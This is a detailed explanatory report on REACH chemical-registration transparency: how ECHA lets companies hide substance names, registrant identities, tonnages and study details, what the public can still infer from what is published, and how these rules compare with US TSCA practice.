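There is little evidence of actual commercial harm. The company that complained to the Ombudsman could only describe what competitors might do with its data, because it was trying to prevent disclosure and could not yet have suffered the consequences. ECHA's procedure does not produce such evidence either, because it asks companies to explain potential harm but does not require them to document past losses.

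By 2016, companies had claimed confidentiality for their names in little more than 1 per cent of dossiers, even though the smallest firms could do so for little more than 100 euros. Most registrants apparently did not think hiding their names was worth the fee and a page of explanation. Those that did claim, in about 600 dossiers, may still have had good reasons.

### Claims under US law

The main US chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, has similar rules. Since Congress amended it in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they submit the information, and to certify that their statements are true. They do not have to justify claims for some information, including customers' names and specific production volumes. They do not pay a fee for each claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review claims on the identity of chemicals that are already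 on the market, but only a sample of at least a quarter of most other claims.

Most US claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, though the exempt categories have no such limit. A company that hid its name in 2018 would have to justify the claim again by 2028, whereas ECHA would normally leave a similar claim in place indefinitely.

US law gives companies stronger protection when the EPA rejects a confidentiality claim. A company has 30 days to sue after the EPA notifies it of the rejection, and if it sues, the EPA generally cannot release the information until the court has ruled. But the law gives much less protection to health and safety studies. Once a chemical is on the market, a company generally cannot claim confidentiality for a study it has submitted to the EPA, except for details that would reveal how it makes the chemical or the proportions in a mixture.

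## What can the public learn when a substance or its maker is not named?

When a company hides the name of a substance, ECHA CHEM still shows the hazard classification, the physical data and the result of every toxicity study. A reader might learn that the substance is a liquid, that it causes skin allergies and that 50 milligrams was the highest dose that had no adverse effect in rats.

### Which names can stay hidden

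The name at stake is usually the IUPAC name, the systematic chemical name from which a chemist can draw the structure. ECHA distinguishes four cases:

| Substance | Can the company hide the IUPAC name? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the hazard classes listed in Article 119(1), and not in EINECS | Yes, with a flag and a sentence of explanation, at no charge | No limit |
| In a listed hazard class, but used only as an intermediate or in research | Yes, if ECHA accepts a paid claim | No limit |
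| In a listed hazard class and new to the market | Yes, if ECHA accepts a paid claim | Six years from registration |
| Any other substance in a listed hazard class | No | Not applicable |

ECHA treats almost any substance missing from EINECS as new. The exceptions are some substances that companies made in the EU before June 2007 without selling them, and some that older rules treated as polymers.

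If a substance is in EINECS, ECHA always publishes its EINECS name and its CAS number, a registry number that anyone can look up to identify the substance. The indefinite protection for intermediates therefore does little to hide the identity of an older chemical.

ECHA calls the substances in the first row "non-hazardous", which slightly overstates their safety. The listed classes leave out some health effects, such as drowsiness and harm to breastfed babies. The list in ECHA's 2024 manual also omits hormone disruption and substances that persist and build up in living things, although the EU made both hazard classes in 2023. Many substances with these hazards also belong to a listed class, such as toxicity to aquatic life, but the name of one that doesn't could stay confidential indefinitely at no cost to the company.

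For intermediates, ECHA checks the use against the type of dossier and the uses section, both of which the company supplies. Monomers, the building blocks of polymers, are a large group that ECHA excludes. It does not accept their use in making polymers as intermediate use when a company wants to hide a hazardous monomer's name, even though the monomer is used up in the process. Polymers are exempt from registration, so their makers have to register the monomers instead.

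Because the six years run from registration, the protection could expire before a company learns that its substance is hazardous. Suppose the maker of the paint additive registers it in March 2019 as harmless and hides the name with a free flag. In 2026 a new study shows that the additive causes skin allergies. The company now needs the six-year protection, which ended in March 2025, so under ECHA's wording the name has to be published online.

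### How a company masks a name

The public name that a company supplies with its claim should reveal as much of the substance's structure as possible without giving away the secret, and it should allow a scientist to understand the substance's properties. ECHA based its system for these names on a Canadian version of a US scheme.

The company makes a public name by replacing parts of the IUPAC name with vaguer terms. For example, it can replace "hexane", a chain of six carbon atoms, with "alkane", which covers chains of any length, or "chloro" with "halo", which could also mean fluorine or bromine. It can also hide the number of atoms or their positions. Each change is one level of masking. The company can use up to three levels, but it must justify the second and third. The first needs no special justification.

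ECHA's manual includes a fluorinated ether among its examples. This table gives its name and three of the public names that ECHA considers acceptable, leaving out the twelve numbers that show the position of each fluorine atom in the first and third:

| What the company masks | Resulting name |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3-ethoxydodecafluoro-2-(trifluoromethyl)hexane |
| The number of fluorine atoms (one level) | 3-ethoxy-polyfluoro-2-(polyfluoromethyl)hexane |
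| The fact that they are fluorine (one level) | 3-ethoxydodecahalo-2-(trihalomethyl)hexane |
| The carbon chain and the positions on it (two levels) | Ethoxydodecafluoro(trifluoromethyl)alkane |

The full name describes a chain of six carbon atoms with twelve fluorine atoms attached. A seventh carbon, with three more fluorines, branches off the second carbon in the chain. The third carbon in the chain has an ethoxy group (two carbons attached through an oxygen atom).

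Even the double-masked name shows that the substance contains a trifluoromethyl group, a carbon atom with three fluorines. That is enough to identify it as one of the PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals known for their persistence. A chemist would expect the fluorinated part of the molecule to resist breaking down in the environment.

They could probably also work out the length of the chain, which the company meant to hide. The name lists twelve fluorine atoms, one trifluoromethyl group and one ethoxy group, so the chain must have room for 14 attachments. A chain of n carbon atoms has 2n + 2 places:

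2n + 2 ≥ 14, so n ≥ 6

If fluorine has replaced all the hydrogen on the chain, as is common in this type of product, n is 6. The formula is then C₉H₅F₁₅O, with a molecular mass of about 414. A laboratory could look for that mass in river water, though it would not know where on the chain the two groups are attached.

The single-masked names hide less by ECHA's count, but they can be less useful for judging hazard. "Polyfluoro" means only that there are several fluorine atoms. A chemist would suspect a PFAS but could not confirm that any carbon atom is fully fluorinated or calculate the mass. "Halo" does not even show whether the substance contains fluorine, chlorine or bromine. The number of levels measures how many parts of the name the company has changed, which is a poor guide to how much useful information is missing for a toxicologist.

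With three levels of masking, the company could mask the ethoxy group, the chain and the number of fluorine atoms together. The resulting name would be something like "alkoxy-polyfluoro-(polyfluoromethyl)alkane", which fits a family of chemicals of different sizes.

Some of ECHA's rules keep hazard information in the name. A company must not mask the metal in an organic metal compound, so readers can see whether it contains cobalt or zinc. It also should not mask only part of a chemical group, because that can make the substance look like a different kind. For example, hiding one oxygen in an acid could make it look like an alcohol.

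ECHA doesn't assess confidentiality flags on substances outside the listed hazard classes, so nobody checks how much the public names of these substances reveal. The substances with the vaguest names may therefore be ones that only their manufacturers have judged harmless.

### What disappears along with the name

When ECHA hides a substance's IUPAC name, it also removes everything from which a reader could easily deduce the name. This includes the CAS number (unless the substance is in EINECS), synonyms, the molecular formula, the range of molecular weights, the structural diagram and machine-readable codes for the structure. If the substance is made of several chemicals, ECHA removes their names too.

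The study records also omit authors, titles and sources, because titles often contain the chemical's name. The year and the type of reference remain. A reader might see that a result came from a journal article published in 2011 but have no way to find the article, even though anyone could read it in a library.

ECHA also withholds the identity of the material the laboratory tested and of any products the substance breaks down into. Breakdown products matter especially for fluorinated chemicals, some of which turn into acids that are more persistent than the original chemical.

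When a company relied on tests of a similar chemical and the substance's name is hidden, ECHA normally also removes the company's explanation of why it used those tests. The public can read the result but can't judge whether the two chemicals are similar enough for it to apply. ECHA does publish the explanation when a company proposes a new test, because it must then ask outsiders for existing data and they need the explanation to respond.

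A user of the product can still learn from the published results that it irritates the skin. But an outside toxicologist can't look for other studies of the substance or run software that predicts toxicity from structure.

### How a hidden name can surface

If one registrant has paid to keep a substance's name confidential but a competitor has not, the name will appear on the substance's dashboard, although the first company's own dossier will still show "confidential".

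The public can also learn a substance's name from outside REACH registration. Another company may have notified a classification for the same substance to ECHA's inventory, or the substance may be on the EU's list of official classifications. If a name is public under any law ECHA administers, ECHA treats it as public under REACH too. A confidentiality claim is therefore most likely to hold when only one company handles the substance, since even an importer unaware of the claim can end it by notifying the substance under its name.

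Companies must claim confidentiality for a trade name separately. If they don't, readers can also look for the name in sales brochures or patents for clues to the substance. They can often identify the manufacturer from the trade name as well.

### Who is behind a registration?

Since 2012, ECHA has published registrants' names by default. For a manufacturer or importer in the EU, ECHA's website gives the company's name and full address. The address comes from the company's account with ECHA and may be that of a head office rather than the factory.

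Foreign manufacturers are harder to trace. Many register through an only representative in the EU, often a consultancy, and the website normally gives the representative's name and address. The representative can instead list the importers that supply the substance and have an importer's name published in place of its own, if that importer agrees in writing. In either case, ECHA does not have to name the foreign manufacturer. Unless the representative is the manufacturer's own subsidiary, a reader may therefore find a consultancy in Dublin and not know whether the chemical comes from Texas or Gujarat.

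A company can also appoint a third-party representative to deal with its competitors when they share data. The representative's name never appears on the website. This arrangement hides the company from its co-registrants, but not from the public unless the company also makes a confidentiality claim.

When the website masks the last four digits of a registration number to protect a company's name, the public can still use the remaining digits to identify the substance, but not the registrant. Customers usually know more because the safety data sheet names their supplier. But distributors may leave the same four digits off the sheet, so their customers may not be able to find the manufacturer's dossier either.

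When a registrant's name is withheld, it is hard for the public to hold the company to account. If the published study summaries look poor, a campaigner can criticise the dossier but can't ask its owner for an explanation. A journalist can't check whether the same company has filed weak evidence on other chemicals, and people living near a plant can't search for everything its owner has registered. ECHA knows who the registrant is and can still demand better data.

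Readers can now also look for company names in the classification inventory. Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026) gave July 2026 as the date when notifiers' names would start to be published, and reported that authorities expected this to help companies agree on how to classify the same substance. According to CIRS Group's *ECHA to Disclose C&L Notifier Names on July 1!*, where companies notified as a group, the inventory names only the representative that submitted the notification. Where the classification comes from a REACH registration, it names the registrant. Companies that asked to stay anonymous had to show that disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests.

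### How many chemicals have no public identity?

The best-known global estimate comes from *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (2020), in which Zhanyun Wang and colleagues combined 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions, including the EU. They found more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, up to three times as many as earlier estimates. Companies had claimed the identities of more than 50,000 as confidential, and up to 70,000 others were ambiguously described.

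According to a summary of a lecture by Wang, published by the University of York, the team covered industrial chemicals but left out specialised categories such as pesticides and medicines. It found about 235,000 different CAS numbers, which let people recognise the same chemical in several countries' lists. Of the roughly 120,000 entries without a CAS number, 50,000 were confidential and 70,000 had some other identifier. Africa and Latin America were largely missing because most countries there had no inventory.

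Confidential and ambiguous entries together make up about a third of the total, but less than half of these are confidential. Chemistry World reported that the 70,000 ambiguous entries are polymers, complex mixtures and biological substances with no distinct chemical identity. REACH has many substances like this. One of ECHA's examples is "Reaction products of Zinc Oxide and Glycerol", which identifies the starting materials but not exactly what they produced. Abolishing confidentiality claims would not make this name more precise, because nobody has hidden anything in it.

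The figure of 50,000 is also rougher than the count of CAS numbers. Without a CAS number, it is hard to tell whether confidential entries in two countries are the same chemical, or whether a chemical kept confidential in one country is named on another's list. The true number of unidentified chemicals could therefore be lower.

Only a minority of the 50,000 can come from REACH registrations. The register held 21,551 substances in 2018, so even if every name in it had been secret, more than 28,000 of the confidential chemicals would have to come from elsewhere. The share from REACH is probably much smaller than this limit. In early 2016, companies had made between four and five confidentiality claims per 100 dossiers. At that rate, the 88,319 registrations of 2018 would have produced about 4,000 claims, many of them for tonnages or company names. This estimate leaves out the free flags, which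 ECHA doesn't assess, on substances outside the listed hazard classes. It also leaves out some names that companies had protected under the law before REACH. The number of names hidden in the register is therefore still uncertain.

A later paper, *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*, cites a count of 128,700 substances with safety data in chemical inventories. Of these, 43,500, again about a third, have undisclosed identities. But that figure isn't specific to REACH and includes substances whose identities simply had not been released, so it can't show whether secrecy has grown or shrunk since 2020.

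In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the specific identities of 1,109 chemicals that had been in the confidential part of its inventory, according to its *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*. That is equivalent to about 2 per cent of the 50,000. The EPA released these names through a programme to review existing confidentiality claims. Under REACH, the six-year limit should make the names of new hazardous substances public without a review, but it does not apply to those that companies have classified as harmless.

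## What do the published tonnage figures show and hide?

ECHA publishes one volume figure for each registered substance, the total tonnage band. This range, such as 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, covers all the registrants together. ECHA also holds two unpublished figures for each company. One is the precise tonnage the company makes or imports in a year. The other is the company's own tonnage band, the range in which it registered, which determines the test data it must submit.

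If the maker of the paint additive is the only registrant and sells all 300 tonnes in the EU, its own band and the total band are the same. With several registrants, the two bands can differ widely.

### How ECHA calculates the total band

ECHA starts with the latest published dossier of each full registration, which means any registration that is not solely for an intermediate. It takes the figures for the last year reported and calculates:

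tonnage counted = manufactured + imported − directly exported − immediately used as an intermediate

ECHA adds up the tonnages for all registrants except those that have claimed their tonnage band as confidential, and publishes the band that contains the total. Each band's upper limit is ten times its lower limit.

In ECHA's own example, the full registrations for a substance add up to 57,782 tonnes, so the published band is 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If one registrant directly exports 50,000 tonnes, the calculation becomes:

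57,782 − 50,000 = 7,782 tonnes

The published band is then 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. That is a reasonable guide to how much of the chemical might end up in products used in Europe. It is less useful to people who live near the exporter's factory, which may still be making and loading the other 50,000 tonnes.

The sum can also mix different years. If one company last updated its dossier in 2018 and another in 2025, ECHA adds an old tonnage to a recent one.

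For some substances the website gives a phrase instead of a tonnage band. "Tonnage data confidential" means that every company with a full registration has claimed confidentiality. "Intermediate use only" means that the only active registrations are for intermediates, and "Ceased manufacture" means that all the registrants have stopped. In ECHA's *Registration Statistics*, an undated count from when the register was smaller, "Intermediate use only" applied to 4,595 of 11,839 substances, or 39 per cent. The public could not tell even roughly how much of these substances companies made.

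### What a confidentiality claim does to the total

Suppose three companies register the same solvent, and none of them exports it or uses it as an intermediate:

| Registrant | Tonnes a year | Published total band if only this company claims confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| B | 300 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| C | 9,500 | 100 to 1,000 |

The true total is 10,400 tonnes, so without any confidentiality claims the published band would be 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. If only B claims, the band stays the same because the other two tonnages add up to 10,100. If only A claims, the sum falls to 9,800 and the band drops one step. If only C claims, the sum falls to 900 and the band drops two steps.

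A confidentiality claim can never raise the published total, so a tonnage band that leaves out some registrants is a minimum. Even a claim that ECHA later rejects can lower the band until the assessment ends.

ECHA used to limit this effect. ECHA (2012) said it would include confidential tonnages in the bands when adding up four or more registrants in a joint submission, because the sum could not reveal any one company's tonnage. If a fourth company with 50 tonnes had joined the solvent registration, C's 9,500 tonnes would have counted despite its claim. The 2012 list of possible bands also included open-ended ones, such as "1+ tonnes", for substances with confidentiality claims, so readers could tell that the real figure might be higher.

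The January 2024 manual does not include the exception for four registrants or the open-ended bands, and none of its examples covers a substance for which only some registrants have claimed confidentiality. Its revision history lists a change to the tonnage calculation in April 2021 but does not describe it. It is unclear whether ECHA has changed the calculation since January 2024.

ECHA can also expose a company's market position by leaving its confidential tonnage out of the total. Suppose C registers without a confidentiality claim and adds one a year later. Anyone who saved the earlier page will see the total fall from at least 10,000 tonnes to less than 1,000. If the other companies' volumes have not changed, C must account for more than 9,000 tonnes. Under the 2012 exception, a claim by one of four or more joint registrants would not have changed the total.

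### Tonnage as a guide to exposure

REACH ties testing to tonnage on the assumption that larger volumes expose more people to larger amounts. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* (Botham, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) calls tonnage a pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate for exposure, which also depends on a chemical's physical properties and on how people use it. The team includes toxicologists from universities, a British health agency and chemical companies such as BASF and Dow. Fifty tonnes of a fragrance ingredient in hand cream could reach far more people than 50,000 tonnes of a liquid that stays inside sealed equipment.

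According to ClientEarth, each company's own tonnage band could help people estimate exposure to a hazardous substance in a particular area, when combined with information on where companies make or import it. Investors could also see which companies depend on substances of very high concern (the EU's term for chemicals with especially serious hazards, such as causing cancer) and press them to find alternatives.

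The local estimates would be crude because the upper end of a band is ten times the lower end, the top band has no upper end, and the published address may not be the factory's. An investor comparing companies needs less precision, so that part of ClientEarth's argument is more convincing.

### Which tests does a company owe?

The better reason to want individual bands is that they determine each company's legal duties. Suppose nine companies each register 90 tonnes of one chemical, and one company registers 810 tonnes of another. Both totals are 810 tonnes, so ECHA publishes the same band for both, 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Only the company registering 810 tonnes must provide a 90-day rat study, because that requirement starts at 100 tonnes per registrant. An outsider who finds no such study in either dossier cannot tell from the published band which absence needs explaining.

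Readers can sometimes learn from the dossier why a study is missing, because a company that has not run a required study should give a reason, which is public unless a confidentiality claim covers it.

Readers can also do some arithmetic. If four companies have full registrations and the total band is 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, at least one of them must have reported 250 tonnes or more:

1,000 ÷ 4 = 250

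At least one company therefore had to provide the 90-day study in the year it reported. For the nine companies, the same calculation gives 100 ÷ 9, or about 11 tonnes, which shows only that at least one of them is in the 10 to 100 tonne band.

The published total isn't a reliable upper limit. Some companies may be missing from it because of confidentiality claims. It also excludes exports, although the duty to register depends on how much a company makes or imports, wherever it sells the chemical. A manufacturer that makes 1,500 tonnes and exports 1,450 falls into the top band for testing but adds only 50 tonnes to the published total.

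How often a data gap is lawful depends on how many chemicals are in the lower tonnage bands. Botham and colleagues put 4,901 substances, or 39 per cent, in the 1 to 10 tonne band, where REACH requires little or no information on repeated exposure, fertility or effects on unborn children. They put 2,335 substances, or 19 per cent, in the top band, where the requirements cover every type of health concern the team considered. The team did not check which studies the dossiers contained, so these figures show only what the law requires at each tonnage. Even in the top band, some studies, such as cancer studies, are required only if other evidence triggers them.

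ECHA relies on each company's tonnage band when it orders companies to fill data gaps. One *Decision on a Compliance Check* gave "all the Registrants subject to Annex IX" until 25 August 2026 to submit long-term toxicity tests on fish and aquatic invertebrates. Annex IX applies from 100 tonnes, so smaller registrants of the same substance did not have to submit those tests. In another decision, ECHA lists the companies and their duties by tonnage band in an appendix, and tells them they need only share the cost of information they themselves must submit.

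A company can therefore save a lot of money by moving to a lower band. In *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation* (2022), ECHA announced that a company could still do so after receiving a draft decision, until ECHA sends it the final one. The change followed a ruling by ECHA's Board of Appeal. A company that moves down this late must prove its volume to ECHA. The public sees only the total, so it may not notice the move.

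### When does a band help a competitor?

In 2015 the EU's General Court upheld ECHA's refusal to release precise tonnages (IEMA, *European court rules against release toxic substances data*). How much a published tonnage band reveals depends mainly on how many companies share the market and what the reader already knows.

If a substance has only one registrant, the total tonnage band gives that company's sales in the EU to within a factor of ten. A potential competitor would learn roughly how big the market is. ECHA accepts this as a possible reason for confidentiality.

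If a substance has only two registrants, each can subtract its own tonnage from the top of the published band to find the most the other could be selling. This reveals more when the company's own sales are close to the top of the band. If the band is 100 to 1,000 tonnes and one company sells 950, its rival must be selling less than 50. If the company sells 120, it can conclude only that its rival sells less than 880.

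With thirty registrants, subtraction gives only a rough figure for the other 29 combined, which is why a large joint submission weakens a claim.

Publishing each company's own tonnage band would reveal more. In the solvent example, everyone would learn that C is in the top band and A and B are one band below, so C leads the market. But C could be selling 1,001 tonnes or a million, because the bands that govern testing stop at "over 1,000". Small companies would lose more privacy because a band of 1 to 10 tonnes is fairly precise, but they could still claim confidentiality.

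### Does REACH require ECHA to publish individual bands?

Article 119(2)(b) makes public "the total tonnage band" within which "a particular substance has been registered". The bands are 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and over 1,000 tonnes. ECHA interprets "total" as the substance's total across all its registrants. Its 2012 notice describes the method but gives no argument for that interpretation. ClientEarth argues that "total" means each registrant's total, so ECHA should publish every company's band except where it has accepted a confidentiality claim.

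ClientEarth first argues that the four bands in the article are the ones that determine what an individual registrant must submit. This is a good point, and it is strengthened by ECHA's own use of figures outside those bands. In ECHA's undated statistics, 2,390 of the 7,244 substances with a tonnage figure had totals above 1,000 tonnes, and four of them exceeded 100 million tonnes. The article's top band would have put all 2,390 together. A top band starting at 1,000 tonnes makes little sense for measuring whole markets, but 1,000 tonnes is the last threshold at which a company's testing duties increase.

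ClientEarth also argues that only "a party submitting the information" can claim confidentiality, so the information must be something that could harm that party. It says a combined total cannot be commercially sensitive for an individual company. This goes too far, because when a substance has only one registrant, the total is that company's own band, and when it has two, one may be able to work out a good deal about the other.

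ECHA's reading fits the rest of the sentence better. The article refers to the band for "a particular substance" without mentioning a registrant, and a substance's "total" naturally means the amount from everyone who registered it. On ClientEarth's reading, "total" would presumably mean everything one company makes and imports. That is possible, but the word would add little, because the company's band already covers both.

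However, ECHA's handling of claims fits poorly with its own interpretation. It assesses each registrant's claim separately, based partly on how narrow the claimed band is, but it publishes a sum. In a large joint submission, a company can pay to protect a band that ECHA would not have published anyway.

The wording does not settle the dispute. ECHA could still give outsiders most of what they need to check the testing by publishing the highest tonnage band in which any member of each joint submission has registered. For the nine companies with 90 tonnes each, that band would be 10 to 100 tonnes, and readers would know that none of them had to provide the 90-day study. Where there are several registrants, the published band would not reveal which was the largest.

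## How much of the safety studies can outsiders read?

A company's tonnage determines which studies it must provide. An outsider has to read those studies to judge whether they support the company's conclusions. ECHA CHEM has a separate record for each study, and the rules on what the public can see differ between the fields in a record.

### Inside a study record

The table follows ECHA's 2024 manual and uses the 90-day rat study of the paint additive as its example. It assumes the additive's name is public.

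| Part of the record | Can the public see it? | In the rat study |
|---|---|---|
| Effect studied, test guideline, results, remarks on the results, year | Always | 50 milligrams was the highest dose without an adverse effect |
| Aims, methods and conclusions | Unless a confidentiality claim covers the study | How the laboratory dosed and examined the rats |
| Identity of the tested material and its breakdown products | Unless a claim covers the study or the identity | The additive's name |
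| Author, title and journal | Usually, if the study is in the published literature | Nothing, because the study is an unpublished laboratory report |
| Laboratory, sponsor, report number and study number | Never | The name of the contract laboratory |
| Attachments, overall remarks and confidential details of the tested material | Never | A file with the measurements for each rat, if the company attached one |

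ECHA never publishes certain fields, including "Any other information on materials and methods including tables". ECHA suggests using this field for the names of animal suppliers, but if a company puts a table of its methods there, the table also stays unpublished, and the company doesn't have to pay a fee or give a reason.

The rules on references can also hide more than they need to. ECHA normally shows the author, title and journal of a published article, but the software removes all three if the registrant has filled in the laboratory, sponsor, report number or study number. Recording which laboratory did the work can therefore make it harder for readers to find an article that is already in libraries.

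Along with the individual records, the dossier has a summary for each type of effect, in which the company says which study it relied on and what it concluded. ECHA began to publish these summaries in 2016. The key values, the description of the key information and the reasons for classifying or not classifying the substance are always public.

### The safety report and the exposure scenarios

ECHA does not publish the chemical safety report, which contains the company's full argument from the studies to the conditions of safe use. Unless the company has claimed confidentiality, the website shows whether the company carried out an assessment, which parts the report contains and which software produced it.

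The case for publishing the report's exposure scenarios is stronger, because companies must attach them to the safety data sheet. ClientEarth argued in 2017 that Article 119(2) therefore required ECHA to publish them in full, unless ECHA had accepted a confidentiality claim. At the time, ECHA published only generic information, without the estimated exposures or the protective measures for each use, and very few dossiers included even that.

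ClientEarth suspected that ECHA was withholding the exposure scenarios because many were poor, and argued that publishing them would push companies to improve them. That seems plausible, although people could be harmed by following bad instructions in the meantime. Publication would add little to that risk, because workers should already be receiving the same instructions in safety data sheets, and it would let outsiders point out mistakes.

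ClientEarth's legal argument is also good, since it relies on the same reading of Article 119(2) that led ECHA to publish company names. ECHA has since made parts of the scenarios public by default, but it does not promise to publish them in full.

### Why ECHA usually has no full report to release

ECHA can't publish most full study reports because it doesn't have them. Article 10 of REACH only requires registrants to submit summaries. An access-to-documents request covers only documents that ECHA holds, so outsiders can't use one to get most full reports.

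ECHA can ask for a report under Article 36 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, which requires companies to keep the information they need for their REACH duties and hand it over without delay if ECHA or a national authority requests it. They must keep it for at least ten years after they last make, import, supply or use the substance. If the maker of the paint additive stops production in 2030 and has no stock left to sell, it could lawfully destroy the rat study in 2040.

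The public can request a report once ECHA has obtained it, but ECHA may refuse to release it. Courts have sometimes ordered EU bodies to disclose studies they hold. An outsider's chance of reading a study therefore depends partly on whether an official has already had a reason to ask for it.

### What can a reader check in a summary?

A toxicologist can use a good robust study summary to compare the doses, number of animals and length of the study with the test guideline. They can also see which organs the laboratory examined and whether the conclusion follows from the reported effects.

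If the summary gives the number of affected animals, the reader can also do some statistics. Suppose that none of the twenty undosed rats in the paint additive study had an enlarged liver, compared with three of the twenty at 50 milligrams. If the additive had no effect, the probability that all three would be in the dosed group is:

(20 ÷ 40) × (19 ÷ 39) × (18 ÷ 38) = 0.115

A result like this would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so the three enlarged livers are weak evidence on their own.

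But the full report may contain something that strengthens the evidence. Suppose the laboratory also measured an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells die. Seventeen of the rats at 50 milligrams have a normal level of 40 units, and the three with enlarged livers have 80. The group average is:

(17 × 40 + 3 × 80) ÷ 20 = 46

The summary would report an average enzyme level of 46 in the dosed rats, against 40 in the undosed rats. A reader could easily take that for ordinary variation. The data for each animal show that the same three rats had both an enlarged liver and a doubled enzyme level, which makes it much harder to call the enlargement harmless.

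Readers also can't repeat the laboratory's statistical tests from averages alone. They need at least a measure of how much the animals varied, and preferably the individual measurements, which would also show whether the laboratory had left any animals out of the analysis.

Readers have even less chance of noticing selective reporting. They cannot tell from the summary that the company omitted an enzyme measurement, and they have no record to check if it left out a whole study. Supporting studies may also have only the shorter, plain study summary.

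Regulators have some grounds for trusting industry studies. The studies generally follow standard test methods and good laboratory practice, a quality system that requires laboratories to document their work and submit to inspections. This makes it harder to invent or lose data, but it offers less protection against a misleading summary, because the company writes the summary after the laboratory has finished its report.

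### Can readers trace a study to its source?

In *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH* (2016), Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues tested how far an outsider could follow the evidence on repeated-dose toxicity in 60 dossiers. Repeated-dose toxicity is the harm a substance does when people or animals take it in day after day. The paint additive's 90-day study tests for this.

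The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment had sorted 178 substances into three groups by how much data was available. The team drew 17 at random from each group and added nine well-studied substances that were going through the EU's procedures for restricting or authorising dangerous chemicals. It extracted everything ECHA had published on the 60 substances by 1 September 2015 and asked three questions:

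- Could a reader identify and obtain the source of each study?
- Did the registrant explain why it had left out a required test?
- Could a reader follow how the registrant had derived its safe levels?

The team did not examine whether the information was accurate.

The team could not identify 328 (63 per cent) of the 523 sources cited in the records. Of these, 284 were study reports or other data belonging to companies, and 31 were publications that anyone could have read if the reference had been complete.

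One substance, the plastic softener DEHP, accounted for about a fifth of the study summaries and made the overall figures look better, because much of the evidence on it came from journals. For the other 59 substances, the team could identify sources for only 29 of the 147 key studies (20 per cent), which carry the most weight in an assessment, and 45 of the 147 supporting studies.

The team also found 62 records in which a registrant had declined to provide a study. Each record gave a broad category of reason, most often "other justification", but only one substance had any further explanation. ECHA's filter removed the field in which registrants were supposed to give their reasons.

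For 52 of the substances, registrants had derived 297 safe levels (or, for a few, minimal-effect levels, which companies use when they cannot establish a safe dose). The table shows how much of the calculation a reader could see.

| What the published page gave | Number of the 297 |
|---|---|
| Overall safety factor | 221 (74 per cent) |
| Individual factors, with reasons | 72 (24 per cent) |
| Type of starting dose, such as the highest without an adverse effect | 199 (67 per cent) |
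| Value of the starting dose | 64 (22 per cent) |

A reader who has the safe level and the overall factor can sometimes work backwards. For the paint additive:

0.25 × 200 = 50 milligrams

This points to the rat study unless another study in the dossier gave the same dose, in which case the reader would have to guess which one the company had used.

The team also requested chemical safety reports from ECHA. It first asked for reports on nine substances, but withdrew the request when ECHA had difficulty meeting the legal deadline, and then asked for five. ECHA held 28 reports on these, averaging 100 pages each, so the team settled for the five from the lead registrants. The reports arrived after 57 working days. The normal limit is 15 working days, with a possible extension of another 15.

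ECHA had blacked out author names for unpublished studies in all five reports, the composition in four, tonnages in two, and manufacturing details in two. In one report it had also removed the discussion of some study results. But the reports generally included explanations for missing tests and fuller reasoning about the safe levels. The website's filter had removed these from every dossier because they might be confidential, whether or not anyone had claimed they were.

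Ingre-Khans and colleagues called the system "semi-transparent". They recommended that the filter remove only information that is actually confidential, and that registrants supply a public version of the safety report. They also wanted ECHA to publish the justifications for confidentiality claims and its decisions on them. They thought all the data behind an assessment should ideally be open to scrutiny. One of the four researchers, Christina Rudén, sat on ECHA's management board, but the agency had no part in the study.

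The percentages for these 60 substances may not hold for the whole register, because the team chose equal numbers from each group and added nine by hand. In many cases where readers could not trace a source, they could still see a summary of the methods and results. Knowing the title of an unpublished report would not have let them read it, but it would have helped them ask the owner for a copy or find out whether another regulator had one.

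ECHA has changed some of its rules since 2015. The new summaries for each type of effect make it easier to link a safe level to a study. Under the 2024 manual, the field that explains the type of evidence is also public unless a confidentiality claim applies, so readers may now find more of the reasons for missing tests. But ECHA still withholds the written justification for each safe level and the author and title of every unpublished study report. The missing authors and titles were the main obstacle in 2015, so outsiders probably still can't trace most of the key studies that belong to companies.

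The proposal for a public version of the safety report looks the most practical. ECHA's release of the five reports has already shown that much of their reasoning can be public. If registrants prepared the redacted versions, nobody would have to wait 57 working days for ECHA to do it. But companies would have an incentive to redact too much, so ECHA would still need to check at least a sample.

### Who owns a study?

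A rival company can learn what the rat study found by reading the summary on ECHA CHEM, but this does not give it the right to use the study in its own registration. Article 10 normally requires the company to lawfully possess the full report or have permission to refer to it, and permission costs money.

Citeline's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties* says that agreements between co-registrants should itemise and justify the cost of each study and provide for reimbursing earlier members when new ones join. If four companies have split the cost of a 200,000-euro study equally, each has paid 50,000 euros. When a fifth joins on the same terms, each company's share falls to 40,000 euros, which the newcomer pays, and the other four get 10,000 euros back each.

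The owner's right to payment is temporary. Under Article 25, another manufacturer or importer may use a study summary for its own REACH registration from 12 years after a company submitted it. The German company that complained to the European Ombudsman registered in January 2010, so others could use the summaries in that dossier from January 2022. Summaries submitted at the final deadline in May 2018 will become free to use in May 2030. Each summary has its own 12-year period, so if a company adds a new one in 2026, others must wait until 2038 to use it without permission.

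These rules apply only to REACH, so companies still worry that a competitor could use a published summary to register abroad without paying.

This risk depends on the other country's law. Britain, for example, kept the ownership requirement when it turned REACH into national law. A published summary is of little use to a free rider if the regulator insists on the full report. The risk is greatest where the regulator accepts summaries and does not check ownership. It is also hard to reduce without making scrutiny harder, because a summary detailed enough for an independent toxicologist may also be detailed enough for a foreign regulator.

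### The food-safety alternative

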